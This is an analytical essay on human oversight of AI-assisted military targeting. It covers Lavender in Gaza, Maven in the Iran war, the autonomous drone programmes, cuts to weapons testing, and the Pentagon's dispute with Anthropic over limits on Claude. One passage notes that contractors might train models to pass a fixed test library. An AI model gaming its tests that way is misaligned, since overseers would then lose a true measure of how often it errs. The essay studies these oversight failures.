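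To catch those errors, an analyst would have to read the intelligence behind the rating and find out who was holding the phone. If that took an hour per person, 300 analysts could check all 37,000 people on the list in about 12 days. The Times describes hundreds of intelligence officers searching for targets, so a proper check was probably feasible, but it would have slowed the bombing considerably.

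Some of +972's sources defended the short check. One argued that in war there is no time to build a case against every junior militant. B. said he trusted a statistical method more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier, and that officers shortened the checks after finding that Lavender was usually right. His point about grief matters, since an angry analyst may see militants everywhere. It supports using the software to propose names, but not skipping the check on them. Patriot crews, who trusted their system too much, had already shown that people check a machine less when it is usually right.

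A legal minimum time for review would not fix this by itself, because more time helps only if the reviewer has evidence that could show the machine is wrong. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, has proposed that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon attacks, with exceptions for urgent defence. B. had 20 seconds and considered himself only "a stamp of approval".

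### The order of 7 October

Israel's limit on how many bystanders an officer could kill was separate from its use of software to select targets. The military leadership set that limit in an order it issued at 1 p.m. on 7 October, while Hamas fighters were still inside Israel. An army could have used Lavender and forbidden any strike that endangered civilians, or accepted 20 deaths for targets that analysts had found by hand.

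According to Kingsley, the order gave mid-ranking officers authority to attack even the lowest-ranking fighters and to risk up to 20 civilians in each strike. The military leadership then changed the limits several times:

| Date | Limit on expected civilian deaths |
|---|---|
| Earlier wars in Gaza | Often none, sometimes up to five, rarely ten or more |
| 7 October 2023 | Up to 20 per strike, on a mid-ranking officer's authority |
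| 8 October | A total of 500 a day across all strikes |
| 10 October | Daily total abolished |
| 5 November | Special permission for more than ten, if the target was a low-ranking militant who posed no imminent threat |
| Late January 2024 | Special permission for nearly all such deadly strikes, except on the most senior Hamas commanders |

Officers gave different accounts of the early limits. B. told +972 that his limit was 15 in the first week, then fell to five and later rose again. Either units had different limits or the officers' memories differ, but both investigations describe a large departure from earlier practice. In October 2023, the monitoring group Airwars documented 136 strikes that each killed at least 15 people, almost five times as many as it had recorded in any comparable period elsewhere.

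The two delegations reinforced each other. Software identified more people to attack, and the order let officers attack more of them without asking a superior. One of +972's sources added about 1,200 people to the home-tracking system on his own initiative because the pace of attacks had dropped. He later considered this a serious decision, and said that nobody at a high level made such decisions.

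A limit of 20 also protected civilians only if officers could count them. Early in the war, the Times found, they often used a simple model for this. The military divided Gaza into 620 sectors, compared phone use in each with its level before the war, and assumed that people had left every building at the same rate:

expected occupants = residents before the war × share of phone use remaining in the sector

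On 16 November 2023 Israel bombed a street on the edge of Gaza City, saying it was targeting a tunnel. Before the war, 16 members of the Malaka family lived in one of the houses there. Assuming phone use in the sector had fallen to a fifth of its prewar level, the model would predict about three people inside. Two surviving brothers counted 52, because relatives had moved in, and said that at least 42 of them died. Lowering the limit to five would not have saved this family, because the estimate would still have been below it.

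Starting in November, American special operations officers warned their Israeli counterparts about the model. Israeli Air Force analysts also urged colleagues to use more drone surveillance. But the military rarely tried to count the civilians it had killed, even in its own reviews, so officers had almost no way to learn how often the model was wrong. Human Rights Watch (2024) concluded that four of Israel's digital tools in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

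### What ministers, lawyers and judges could have known

A senior officer told the Times that the military changed its rules because it believed Israel faced an existential threat and feared an invasion from Lebanon. The Times attributes the order to the military leadership and does not report whether the cabinet approved it. Ministers did know of some of its consequences. Four officers who helped choose targets said that strikes endangering more than 100 civilians needed approval from senior generals or, sometimes, from the political leadership.

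Ministers who had not seen the order could have asked about it within weeks, because the IDF publicised the Gospel on 2 November and +972 described the permitted levels of civilian deaths later that month. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu had promised on 7 October to turn Hamas's hiding places "into rubble", so officers had good reason to think that their political principals wanted heavy bombing. Shirking is therefore an unlikely explanation for the death toll. Drift on the details is possible, since nobody has shown that a minister knew about the 20-second check or the moving threshold.

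Military lawyers were closer to the decisions. A group of officers, often including a lawyer, is usually supposed to analyse each planned attack. An officer from a target room told +972 Magazine that the army's international law department had never before given "sweeping approval" for so many civilian deaths. If that is right, the lawyers knew about the looser limits and approved them for a whole class of targets. The IDF denies giving approval in this way. The lawyers had considerable discretion because the law does not define an excessive civilian toll or a feasible precaution in numbers.

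In 2006 Israel's Supreme Court ruled that some targeted killings are lawful, but only if the state has well-founded information about the person and an independent investigation follows. Relying on a voice check to vet a list with a known error rate would be hard to defend under the first condition. Judges could test whether either condition was met only if somebody brought them the records. According to five of +972's sources, target files include an estimate of how many civilians an attack is likely to kill, but nobody could check these estimates without a count of the dead.

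The Times found that by December 2024 the military had dismissed two officers over the air campaign, both for a drone strike that killed foreign aid workers, and that prosecutors had charged nobody. A panel appointed by the chief of staff was examining hundreds of strikes. Israel faced a genocide case at the International Court of Justice and maintained that it complied with international law.

Outside pressure had more effect than any of these bodies. Israel began to tighten its rules in November 2023 amid a global outcry, and +972's sources said American pressure helped end the mass targeting of junior militants in their homes. Fire-alarm oversight therefore worked to some extent, but only after the heaviest bombing, and a shortage of munitions also encouraged restraint.

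### American targeting in the war with Iran

The United States delegated in both ways before and during its war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reported that the Trump administration had lowered the level of authorisation required for lethal force and ended a Pentagon programme for reducing civilian harm. The Pentagon also cut the civilian harm reduction team at Central Command, which oversees the war, from ten people to one, according to *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (Zhang, 2026).

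The main software was the Maven Smart System, made by the data company Palantir. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, as saying that Maven combined radar signals, drone and satellite images and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield. By his description, it also identified the American unit best placed to hit a target and proposed how to attack and which munitions to use. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) cites a Reuters report that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes.

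*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reported that American and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets with Maven's help in the first 24 hours of the war, or about one every 86 seconds. That is the pace of the attacks, not the time anyone spent on each target. Human reviewers would also have looked over targets in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike, according to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*.

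On that first day, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. O'Connor reports 156 civilian deaths, including 120 children, while Iranian state media reported 182 deaths. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) still listed the building as a military target because it had once belonged to a neighboring naval base. According to Just Security, satellite images show that a fence had separated it from the base between 2013 and 2016.

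Semafor's sources blamed people rather than AI. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) reports that officials who described an unreleased Pentagon review to Bloomberg named overreliance on AI as one cause, along with flawed intelligence, old imagery and staff cuts. The two accounts are compatible, because software that draws on an outdated database produces outdated targets faster, and a reviewer who consults the same database will confirm them. According to The Decoder, some targeting experts suggest that software could also have helped, since an automated comparison with a public map might have flagged the school.

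Three sources told CNN that senior commanders had bypassed repeated alerts about outdated intelligence for "expediency". The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that the alerts were built into the Pentagon's target-development platform. If the sources are right, the commanders had better information than B. had in Gaza and chose not to act on it.

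There is little public evidence that such tools reduce civilian deaths overall. The IDF told The Washington Post that its tools had, "if anything", minimised collateral damage. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) examined the US military's early use of AI in Somalia and found no evidence that it reduced harm. Civilian harm rose there after the military introduced Maven, but that alone does not show that the software caused the rise. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the State and Defense Departments, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the results afterwards.

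After Minab, the Pentagon left out a standard part of that check. Cohen reported for CNN in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence* that by early July leaders had not ordered the third stage of the damage assessment, in which DIA analysts usually review all the relevant intelligence. An official replied that an independent investigation had replaced it, but CNN's sources suspected another motive. A year earlier, a DIA assessment had angered the White House by contradicting President Trump's claim that American strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear facilities, and the agency's director later lost his job. In Feaver's terms, punishment, which is supposed to deter shirking, may have discouraged monitoring in this case.

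In March more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether Maven had identified the school as a target, according to Air Force Times. Investigators submitted their findings to Central Command in April, but members of Congress were still demanding them in July. Fox News asked Trump that month whether he would release the findings, and he said he would have to speak to the generals. The Pentagon had not published them by late November.

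## Mass drone programmes, from Replicator to Autonomous Warfare Command

In Gaza and Iran, people attacked targets that software had proposed. Since 2023 the Pentagon has also been trying to buy armed drones, first in the thousands and then in the hundreds of thousands, that are autonomous enough to need less and less piloting. Because political leaders have asked for this openly, the programmes are a good place to separate what those leaders chose from what officials below them did without their knowledge.

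### Replicator's two years

In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, announced Replicator, a response to China's military build-up. The Belfer Center gives the programme's goal as "multiple thousands" of autonomous systems within 24 months, cheap enough that commanders could accept losing them in combat. Reuters put the cost at $1 billion. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), a Pentagon office that buys from commercial technology companies, chose aerial and maritime drones in the first two rounds. In September 2024 officials added a second phase for weapons that detect and destroy enemy drones.

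One early purchase was the Switchblade 600, an armed drone that can circle an area before it dives at a target. Its manufacturer, AeroVironment, began deliveries in 2024, and its chief executive called the company the "poster child" of the initiative, according to Aviation Today (2025).

By the August 2025 deadline, the military had received hundreds of drones, not thousands. T.S. Allen, who had run the first phase at DIU until that summer, said that thousands more were on contract and still in production, and called the result "sort of, mission accomplished". If he was right, Replicator was late but had not failed. Outsiders cannot check his account because the exact number is classified, according to The Washington Times (2025).

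DIU had earlier reported that it was on track to deliver the planned quantity, according to the Belfer Center. But the Wall Street Journal found, according to Responsible Statecraft, that some of the chosen systems were unreliable, or too expensive or slow to make in quantity, and that others were unfinished or existed only as a concept when DIU selected them. The Pentagon also struggled to buy software that could command large numbers of different drones, which was central to the plan.

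DefenseScoop's *DOD touts ‘successful transition’ for Replicator initiative — but questions linger* (2025) quotes the Congressional Research Service, which reported that some members of Congress had found it difficult to get information about Replicator and had asked about its capabilities, its systems and how units would use them. The service warned that a lack of information, classified or unclassified, could raise doubts about whether the Defense Department had properly analysed the programme's capabilities and costs. Officials declined to give DefenseScoop details of the programme's status, cost and progress.

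There is a reasonable case for hiding the types and numbers of drones from China, which could prepare against them. That risk is a much weaker reason for telling the committees so little, because they routinely handle classified material. The committees needed to know which systems DIU had chosen, and why, to judge whether it was buying finished weapons or weapons that were still only ideas.

In November 2025 the Pentagon told The Washington Times that the whole portfolio had moved to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), a new body within Special Operations Command. By then Hicks and Allen had left, DIU's director had resigned and DIU no longer had the programme, leaving few people who could answer for the original target. Replicator's supporters argued that its more important achievement was changing how the department buys new technology. That may be true, but it is much easier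 to claim than delivering a set number of drones by a set date.

### Two accidents with drone boats

Some problems became public because insiders talked to reporters. In August 2025 Reuters described a Navy test off California in July, drawing on videos and interviews with a dozen people familiar with the programme. An autonomous boat stalled, and while officials scrambled to fix a software fault, a second boat hit its side, vaulted over the deck and crashed back into the water. The boats came from two rival companies, Saronic and BlackSea Technologies.

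A few weeks earlier, in a separate test, a support boat was towing another BlackSea vessel when the vessel suddenly accelerated. The support boat capsized and its captain went into the water. The captain was rescued and declined medical attention.

Reuters' source blamed both accidents on a mixture of software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' own systems and external autonomy software. Such faults are easy to miss because a boat builder and a software company can each test their own product without either testing the two together. Patriot's false missile tracks probably arose in a similar way, when radars that worked properly alone interfered with each other in the field.

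Tests exist to find such faults, and a collision during a test off California does far less harm than one during a conflict in the Taiwan Strait. Civilians also reacted to the faults. DIU indefinitely paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied control software for some of the vessels. L3Harris defended its product. Steven Feinberg, the deputy secretary of defense, questioned Navy officials closely about their autonomous boats and was unimpressed by some of them, according to people briefed on the meeting. Three months earlier, the Navy's purchasing unit had advertised a demonstration of the software for BlackSea's boats as "a major step forward".

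The timing of the accidents is more worrying than the accidents themselves, because the Navy had already committed at least $160 million to BlackSea, which was building dozens of boats a month. When boats are built before testing is finished, engineers must correct each fault in every existing boat, and the more boats there are, the more reason a programme office has to describe the fault as minor.

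### The case for speed

The main argument for accepting such risks comes from the war in Ukraine. Senators and officials made it at a Senate Armed Services Committee hearing in March 2026, *To Receive Testimony on the American Small Drone Industrial Base* (2026). Jack Reed, the committee's senior Democrat, said that drones now cause more than half of all battlefield casualties in Ukraine. Travis Metz, who managed the Pentagon's Drone Dominance programme, estimated that Ukraine had built about 4.5 million drones in the previous year and would build around 6 million in 2026. Senator Jeanne Shaheen, a Democrat who had just returned from Odesa, said she had heard there that Ukrainians revise their drone designs every two weeks.

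The argument about China is more about manufacturing. Roger Wicker, the committee's Republican chairman, said Chinese companies had captured over 90 per cent of the world market for small non-military drones, and American drones cost 5 to 25 times as much as Chinese ones. A country that cannot make motors and batteries cheaply in peacetime would struggle to replace thousands of lost drones a week in a war.

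The Drone Dominance programme is the response to both problems. President Trump ordered it in June 2025, Hegseth issued instructions in July, and Congress set aside $2.5 billion for small drones in that year's budget reconciliation law. Twenty-five companies brought their drones to Fort Benning, Georgia, in early 2026 for a 14-day contest. The Pentagon planned to order 30,000 one-way attack drones from the winners at $5,000 each, and to hold three more contests six months apart.

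Wicker expected 300,000 drones by 2027. The first orders are for 30,000 drones at about $5,000 each, which comes to about $150 million of the $1.1 billion the programme has committed. That leaves $950 million for the other 270,000, or roughly $3,500 each, so the plan works only if prices fall. Metz hoped to get the price below $2,000 per drone.

The senators were impatient mainly with the programme's slowness. Shaheen doubted that a six-month cycle could compete with a two-week one. Senator Richard Blumenthal, another Democrat, wanted an effort on the scale of the nuclear arms programme. He told Metz and his colleague Owen West that he did not see how they could run their programme without visiting Ukraine. Officials who hurried were therefore doing what the senators wanted, which Feaver calls "working" as opposed to "shirking".

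The Ukrainian evidence supports cheap, numerous and quickly revised drones more clearly than it supports autonomous ones. According to Reuters, the boats that neutralised Russia's Black Sea Fleet were primarily remote-controlled and cost about $250,000 each, while the Navy wanted swarms that move without human command, at up to a few million dollars a boat. A war with China would probably also require different weapons from the war in Ukraine. Metz conceded that many of the small drones he was buying lack the range for many missions in the Pacific. DAWG is responsible for the larger attack drones and boats.

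Jamming is a stronger justification for autonomy. A radio-controlled drone is useless once an enemy blocks its signal, so companies at Fort Benning tried fibre-optic cables that unspool behind the drone, and software that recognises the target and steers the drone through the last 100 metres. Metz said the next contest, due in August, would include jamming of satellite navigation and communications, which would push companies towards drones that do not need constant piloting.

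Reed said that large numbers of autonomous systems increase the chance of miscalculation, and asked what the department was doing about command and control. He had used most of his time, which left Metz 28 seconds to answer. Metz joked that the subject needed 28 hours, then said that operators were "on the loop" 100 per cent of the time and that government lawyers had been involved at every step.

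That assurance is hard to reconcile with the plan for August. An operator cannot halt an attack through a jammed radio link. Controlling the drone by cable avoids this problem, as would having it abandon the attack when the link fails, but if the drone continues alone, nobody is on the loop for those seconds. Metz may have meant only that each drone has an operator assigned to it. This is hard to establish in a hearing where each senator has only a few minutes.

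### A portfolio manager, then a new command

In mid-2026 Hegseth tried to bring the scattered programmes under one official. He ordered the creation of a "direct reporting portfolio manager" for unmanned offensive and defensive systems (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*).

On 30 September Hegseth went further and announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, the military's twelfth combatant command by Peniston's count (2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). A combatant command directs forces from several services, either in one region, as Central Command does, or for one function, as Cyber Command does. The services normally recruit, train and equip those forces. Hegseth wants the new command to have "service-like authorities" as well, so that it can "fuse procurement with operations at scale" (quoted in Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). Each service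 will also set up a component of the command, according to *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026).

Putting buyers and users in one organisation could shorten the path from a fault to its correction. Army offices each knew part of what was wrong with Patriot before 2003, but none of them had to fix it. A commander who controls the money and whose own troops suffer from a bad drone would have both the motive and the means to fix it. But the same commander would also have chosen the drone, so complaining to Congress about it, as a separate service might, would mean criticising the command's own purchase.

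Owen West, who had been DIU's director, and Max Strasiser, a senior enlisted Navy SEAL, lead the team that is preparing the command, which Hegseth named Project Agincourt. On 30 November they sent senior officials a one-page memo with the following dates, which DefenseScoop obtained and Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, published:

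| Deadline | Step |
|---|---|
| 4 December 2026 | Send guidance to the forces and direct the services on careers in robotics |
| 31 December 2026 | Confer with Congress on powers to buy weapons and act like a service |
| 7 January 2027 | Send President Trump a choice for the first permanent commander |
| 1 October 2027 | Reach initial operational capability |

Vincent writes that a new unified command requires authorisation in statute, but the general law on combatant commands lets the president establish one and notify Congress afterwards. Hegseth wants more than an ordinary command, however, and only Congress can grant it lasting powers to buy weapons and manage forces where existing law gives those powers to others. Only Congress can provide the money, and the Senate would have to confirm a four-star commander. According to Myers (2026), in *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder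 Hegseth’s new autonomous command*, the start-up funds are meant to come from a new reconciliation bill that may not pass.

West and Strasiser wrote that if Congress does not legislate, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". Available authorities are those Hegseth already has, such as the power to decide which office manages a purchase. He cannot delegate an exemption from the law or money that Congress has not appropriated.

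Within those limits, Hegseth could still build much of the command before Congress agreed to it. NATO's nuclear arrangements grew this way around 1960, but this time Hegseth announced the plan publicly a year ahead, and a Senate committee had itself proposed a robotics command in June. If Congress does not vote because its calendar is crowded, delegation is a stopgap that members can later undo. If Congress rejects the powers and Hegseth delegates equivalent ones anyway, he will be defying one of his principals.

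### Fewer independent testers

Testers matter more as weapons purchases become larger and faster. The Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees trials in which ordinary troops use a weapon under realistic conditions, as well as live-fire tests of whether it destroys its target and survives damage. The services run most of these trials. DOT&E checks that they are adequate and conducted honestly, and reports to both the defence secretary and Congress. Congress created the office in 1983 after scandals over the M16 rifle, which malfunctioned in Vietnam, and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun, which failed its tests.

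In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to eliminate every function the law did not require and shrink to 30 civilians and 15 military staff, according to DefenseScoop. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, examined the results in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). The budget figures below are from the Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026).

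| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised civilian posts | 126 in May 2025 | 30 in June 2025 |
| Weapon programmes it oversees | 265 in fiscal 2024 | 173 in fiscal 2025 |
| Annual budget | $336.1 million enacted for 2026 | $112.4 million requested for 2027 |

Staff counts vary. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) notes that the office had filled only 106 of its 126 posts, while a defence official told Military Times (2025) that it had 94 staff, including 12 military. GAO's breakdown by branch indicates that the office had recovered to 45 civilian posts by January 2026. The cut was still severe. The office received about $1.60 of every $1,000 in the department's research and testing budget in 2026, and would receive about 33 cents under the 2027 request.

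In the order, Hegseth justified the cuts by saying that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons, and that the department expected to save more than $300 million a year. The 2027 request is only $224 million below the 2026 budget, so either the estimate was too high or some of the savings are elsewhere. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* reported that former senior officials agreed the cuts could speed up fielding but feared the loss of an independent check.

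GAO found that each remaining staff member had more programmes to cover, some in unfamiliar fields, and that gaps had opened in areas such as electronic warfare, which is very important for drones. Programmes left the oversight list for reasons including cancellations, mergers and decisions that oversight was no longer necessary. The order also ended support from contractors who managed the department's test data. In August Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats, cited GAO's finding that testing staff had struggled without those data for about two months (Office of Senator Warren (2026)). They asked Hegseth to reverse the cuts and to produce the analysis behind them.

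Much of GAO's evidence about consequences comes from DOT&E officers, who had lost colleagues and could be expected to be pessimistic. GAO reported a higher risk that troops would receive weapons with undocumented faults, but it did not report a case in which this had happened. A later audit would have trouble finding such a case, however, because nobody would have documented the fault.

Drone Dominance offers a partial substitute. At Fort Benning, about 100 service members flew the drones after two hours' training on each type, scored them on realistic missions and judged whether they would take them to war. Metz said this had "removed the bureaucratic filter". The exercise is a good way to learn whether a soldier can use a drone to hit something 10 kilometres away. But the criteria he described, ease of use and lethality, do not measure how often a drone hits the wrong thing, and soldiers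 who want better weapons quickly are less independent of the programme than DOT&E is.

The public has also lost access to past findings. By the end of July 2026, DOT&E had removed all its unclassified annual reports from its website. *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) reported that congressional leaders were demanding an explanation. Warren and Norcross argue that the law requires unclassified reports. The passage they quote requires the director to send Congress an unclassified version, which is not quite the same as posting it online. Members who receive one could publish it themselves.

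The administration has also reduced monitoring after attacks by ending the Pentagon's civilian-harm programme and cutting Central Command's team. A commander could use thousands of cheap drones with little idea of their error rate, because there are few test officers to estimate how often a weapon will hit the wrong target and few harm specialists to find out how often it did.

Hegseth has meanwhile begun monitoring officials for delay. On 5 November he told them to record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone weapons as a "risk of inaction" and to report it to the task force responsible for those weapons, according to Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*. Drones do endanger bases, and officials often refuse requests because refusing is safe for them. Legal reviews also continue under the order. But an official now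 creates an adverse record by blocking a faulty jammer and not by approving it, so the incentive is only to approve.

### Weapons that change every week

Testers used to examine weapons that stayed much the same for years. Metz told the senators that the small drones' software "may have models retrained on a nightly or weekly basis", because an enemy can find a countermeasure within two weeks. A drone that a soldier launches in June may therefore behave differently from an identical-looking one that testers flew in March.

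Some updates improve a drone's aim, and others move it from one class of weapon to another. Consider an invented attack drone that flies at 100 kilometres an hour and receives three updates after its first approval:

| Version | What the drone does | Class under Directive 3000.09 |
|---|---|---|
| As first fielded | Follows the vehicle its pilot picked for the last 100 metres | Semi-autonomous |
| First update | Follows that vehicle for the last 5 kilometres | Semi-autonomous |
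| Second update | After losing sight of the vehicle, searches for the same one | Semi-autonomous, if it can tell vehicles apart |
| Third update | If it cannot find that vehicle, attacks another of the same type | Autonomous |

The first update lengthens the time without a pilot from under 4 seconds to 3 minutes, but the class stays the same because a person still chose the target. The third update may be a few lines of code, and an engineer could write it to avoid wasting drones without thinking of it as a decision to let a machine select whom to attack.

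The directive covers this by requiring that changed software be retested and that substantially altered weapons go back to the three senior officials for review. A drone that had been exempt from their review as semi-autonomous would need it before anyone fielded the third update. In each case, though, the programme office has to notice that a change triggers one of these requirements and report it.

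Gradual change makes noticing difficult. Suppose that a drone attacks the wrong target in 1 per cent of cases when officials approve it, and that each weekly update makes such mistakes 3 per cent more frequent than the week before. No affordable test would distinguish 1 per cent from 1.03 per cent. After a year the rate would be

1% × 1.03⁵² ≈ 4.7%

A tester who compares each version only with the one before will see nothing wrong. Comparing each version with the approved one, as the directive's wording implies, would reveal the cumulative change after some months. A drone that never needed senior approval has no approved version to compare against, unless its programme office keeps one.

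Thoroughly retesting every update with real flights is impractical. Showing an error rate below 1 per cent takes about 300 trials, so weekly updates to one model would require 15,600 flights a year. If each flight destroyed a $5,000 drone, the tests would cost $78 million a year, more than half the value of the programme's first orders.

Programmes will therefore rely mainly on simulation and recorded data, with occasional flights to check that the simulation remains realistic. This could work well, since software companies already test updates automatically every night. A library of difficult cases, such as ambulances, tractors and friendly vehicles, would catch many mistakes before an update reached the troops. But the library needs an independent owner, or contractors will gradually train their models to pass its tests. GAO suggested that Congress consider whether the Pentagon needs its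 own repository of digital test data, which would be a good place to keep the library.

### Open policy and hidden drift

Most of this history was deliberate policy. Trump and Hegseth said in public orders and budget documents that they wanted drones quickly, that caution was the greater danger and that the testing office was too large. Congress paid for the drones, and many of its members wanted more. Voters who dislike the result can blame the leaders who chose it, which is how civilian control should work.

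Congress and the defence department disagreed about funding for weapons testing. Congress gave the Pentagon's operational testing office, DOT&E, $336.1 million for 2026, close to what the office had spent the year before. Section 904 of that year's defence law also told the secretary to request "sufficient" money for the office to do its job. Four months later the department requested a third as much. According to Warren and Norcross, it had also not provided an analysis of the cuts that Congress had required. The secretary would presumably reply that a smaller office can do its job, and the word "sufficient" allows that reading. As with the A-10 law, a specific requirement, such as a minimum number of staff, would leave less room for interpretation.

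Replicator is a more likely case of drift. Hicks promised thousands of working systems, and she presumably did not intend DIU to choose some that existed only as concepts. It is not publicly known whether anyone told her how unfinished they were. Officials who reported being on track may have been optimistic that the factories would catch up. If they knew better, they were shirking, and the classification of the numbers protected those officials as well as the programme.

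The middle tier of acquisition, a fast purchasing route, is the hardest to classify. It lets the services prototype and field weapons without many of the usual steps, and GAO heard concerns that they might be using it to avoid operational and live-fire testing. A programme manager who avoided testing this way would be following the secretary's wishes but going against those of Congress, which in 2024 had provided $10.6 million for closer oversight of such programmes. By February 2026, DOT&E was overseeing only 15 of about 110 of these programmes, so it had little chance of learning how often the others avoided testing.

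## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over limits on use

While the Pentagon was shrinking the office that tests its weapons, one of its suppliers, the American AI company Anthropic, objected that its model Claude was too unreliable for some weapons. Claude is a large language model, software that learns patterns from vast amounts of text and can then answer questions, write code and carry out tasks. American defence and intelligence agencies have used it since 2024, but Anthropic's terms barred them from using it for fully autonomous weapons or the mass surveillance of Americans. When the company refused to drop those limits in February 2026, President Trump ordered the whole government to stop using its products.

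### From contract to ban

The fullest account of the dispute is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin reviewed both sides' emails and sworn statements. The Pentagon did not object to the limits at first. Its counterintelligence agency cleared Anthropic for top secret work after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 the department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. That autumn it discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, its AI platform for military and civilian staff, and told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on weapons and surveillance.

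In January 2026 American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, reportedly with some help from Claude. The Congressional Research Service relays reports that Anthropic asked how the military was using its model, that officials feared the company might object to some uses, and that the Pentagon therefore asked AI companies to allow use for "all lawful purposes". But the court record shows that the Pentagon had made this demand months before the raid, so the raid cannot have started the dispute, though it may have hardened both sides' positions.

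Hegseth extended the demand to every supplier on 9 January. In his AI strategy memorandum (Department of War, 2026), he gave officials 180 days, until 8 July, to put "any lawful use" into all contracts for AI services. He also wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". *Alignment* is the degree to which an AI system does what people intend.

On 24 February Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave him until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. If Amodei did not, Hegseth would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label Congress created to keep saboteurs out of sensitive systems. Hegseth also said he might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

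Just over an hour before the deadline, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the Pentagon and others to phase it out. Hegseth then barred any company that does business with the military from doing any business with Anthropic. The war with Iran began the next day, and Claude reportedly helped organise the first attacks, a use the phase-out period allowed. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March, and Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March.

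### What each side argued

Amodei accepted that autonomous weapons might one day be critical to national defence, but wrote that current frontier systems were "simply not reliable enough" to power them. In a January email to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, he said that the limits came from Anthropic's knowledge of how its models behave and fail, and that the company was not second-guessing how the department runs its operations.

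Amodei's argument about surveillance was also partly technical, because Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. But he mainly argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Anthropic can help design tests of whether Claude confuses a tractor with a tank, but it has no special authority on whether surveillance law is adequate, which is a political question. The company also told the court that dropping the limits would contradict its "deeply held values", so a more reliable model might not have ended the dispute.

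Hegseth objected to Anthropic setting the limits. At the February meeting he called the company's concerns "understandable", according to its head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute. But he said no supplier would hold a veto over the department. In his public statement on the 27th he wrote that the president and the American people, "not unelected tech executives", would decide what the armed forces do.

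Michael made the practical case in a four-page memorandum, which was the government's entire justification for the designation. He wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. In a later sworn statement, he said Anthropic had stated at a December 2025 meeting that the department would have to call the company "in real time" to get an exception to one of its limits. If that is accurate, an officer under attack might have had to phone a company for permission, which would be a serious objection to the terms. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other part in operational decisions, and Amodei said the company had never objected to a particular operation.

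The department presented the law as the proper limit, but the law allows a great deal. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress had not legislated on the military's use of AI models or on how reliable they must be. The department can rewrite Directive 3000.09, its own policy, which permits autonomous weapons that pass review. "Any lawful use" would therefore have let the department build Claude into such a weapon once its own officials approved. Government lawyers also decide what counts as lawful, sometimes in opinions that even the senators responsible for oversight struggle to obtain, as happened with the CIA's drone strikes.

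Michael is one of the three officials who review an autonomous weapon before formal development. He was therefore negotiating to remove Anthropic's objection when he would also have had to judge whether a weapon running Claude was reliable enough. In his January memorandum, Hegseth also told him to set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive requirements not set by statute. It is unclear whether the board can waive the requirements of Directive 3000.09.

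The argument about weapons was over a possible future use, because as of a late April 2026 Congressional Research Service report, no frontier model was publicly known to run inside an American autonomous weapon. Anthropic's terms did allow the military to use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations.

### What the supplier can see

Anthropic knows far more than the Pentagon about how Claude was trained and where it fails, while the Pentagon knows what it uses Claude for. Once Anthropic hands the model to the department or a contractor for use on classified networks, it cannot read users' requests, alter the model or shut it down, according to evidence that the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found undisputed. A monitoring tool in Claude Gov, the version for national security agencies, scores requests for risk, but Anthropic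 cannot see the scores and the tool cannot block anything.

Anthropic therefore could not check whether the department kept its promise to observe the limits. In the inequality from Feaver's model, the department is now the party deciding whether to keep to the terms. If Anthropic had a 2 per cent chance of discovering a forbidden use, the penalty would have to be 50 times the department's gain to deter it. The company's best chance of finding out was to ask other contractors. When an Anthropic executive asked one about Claude's use in an operation, Michael cited the question as evidence of a "hostile posture". Amodei had told the department that the company did not object to that use.

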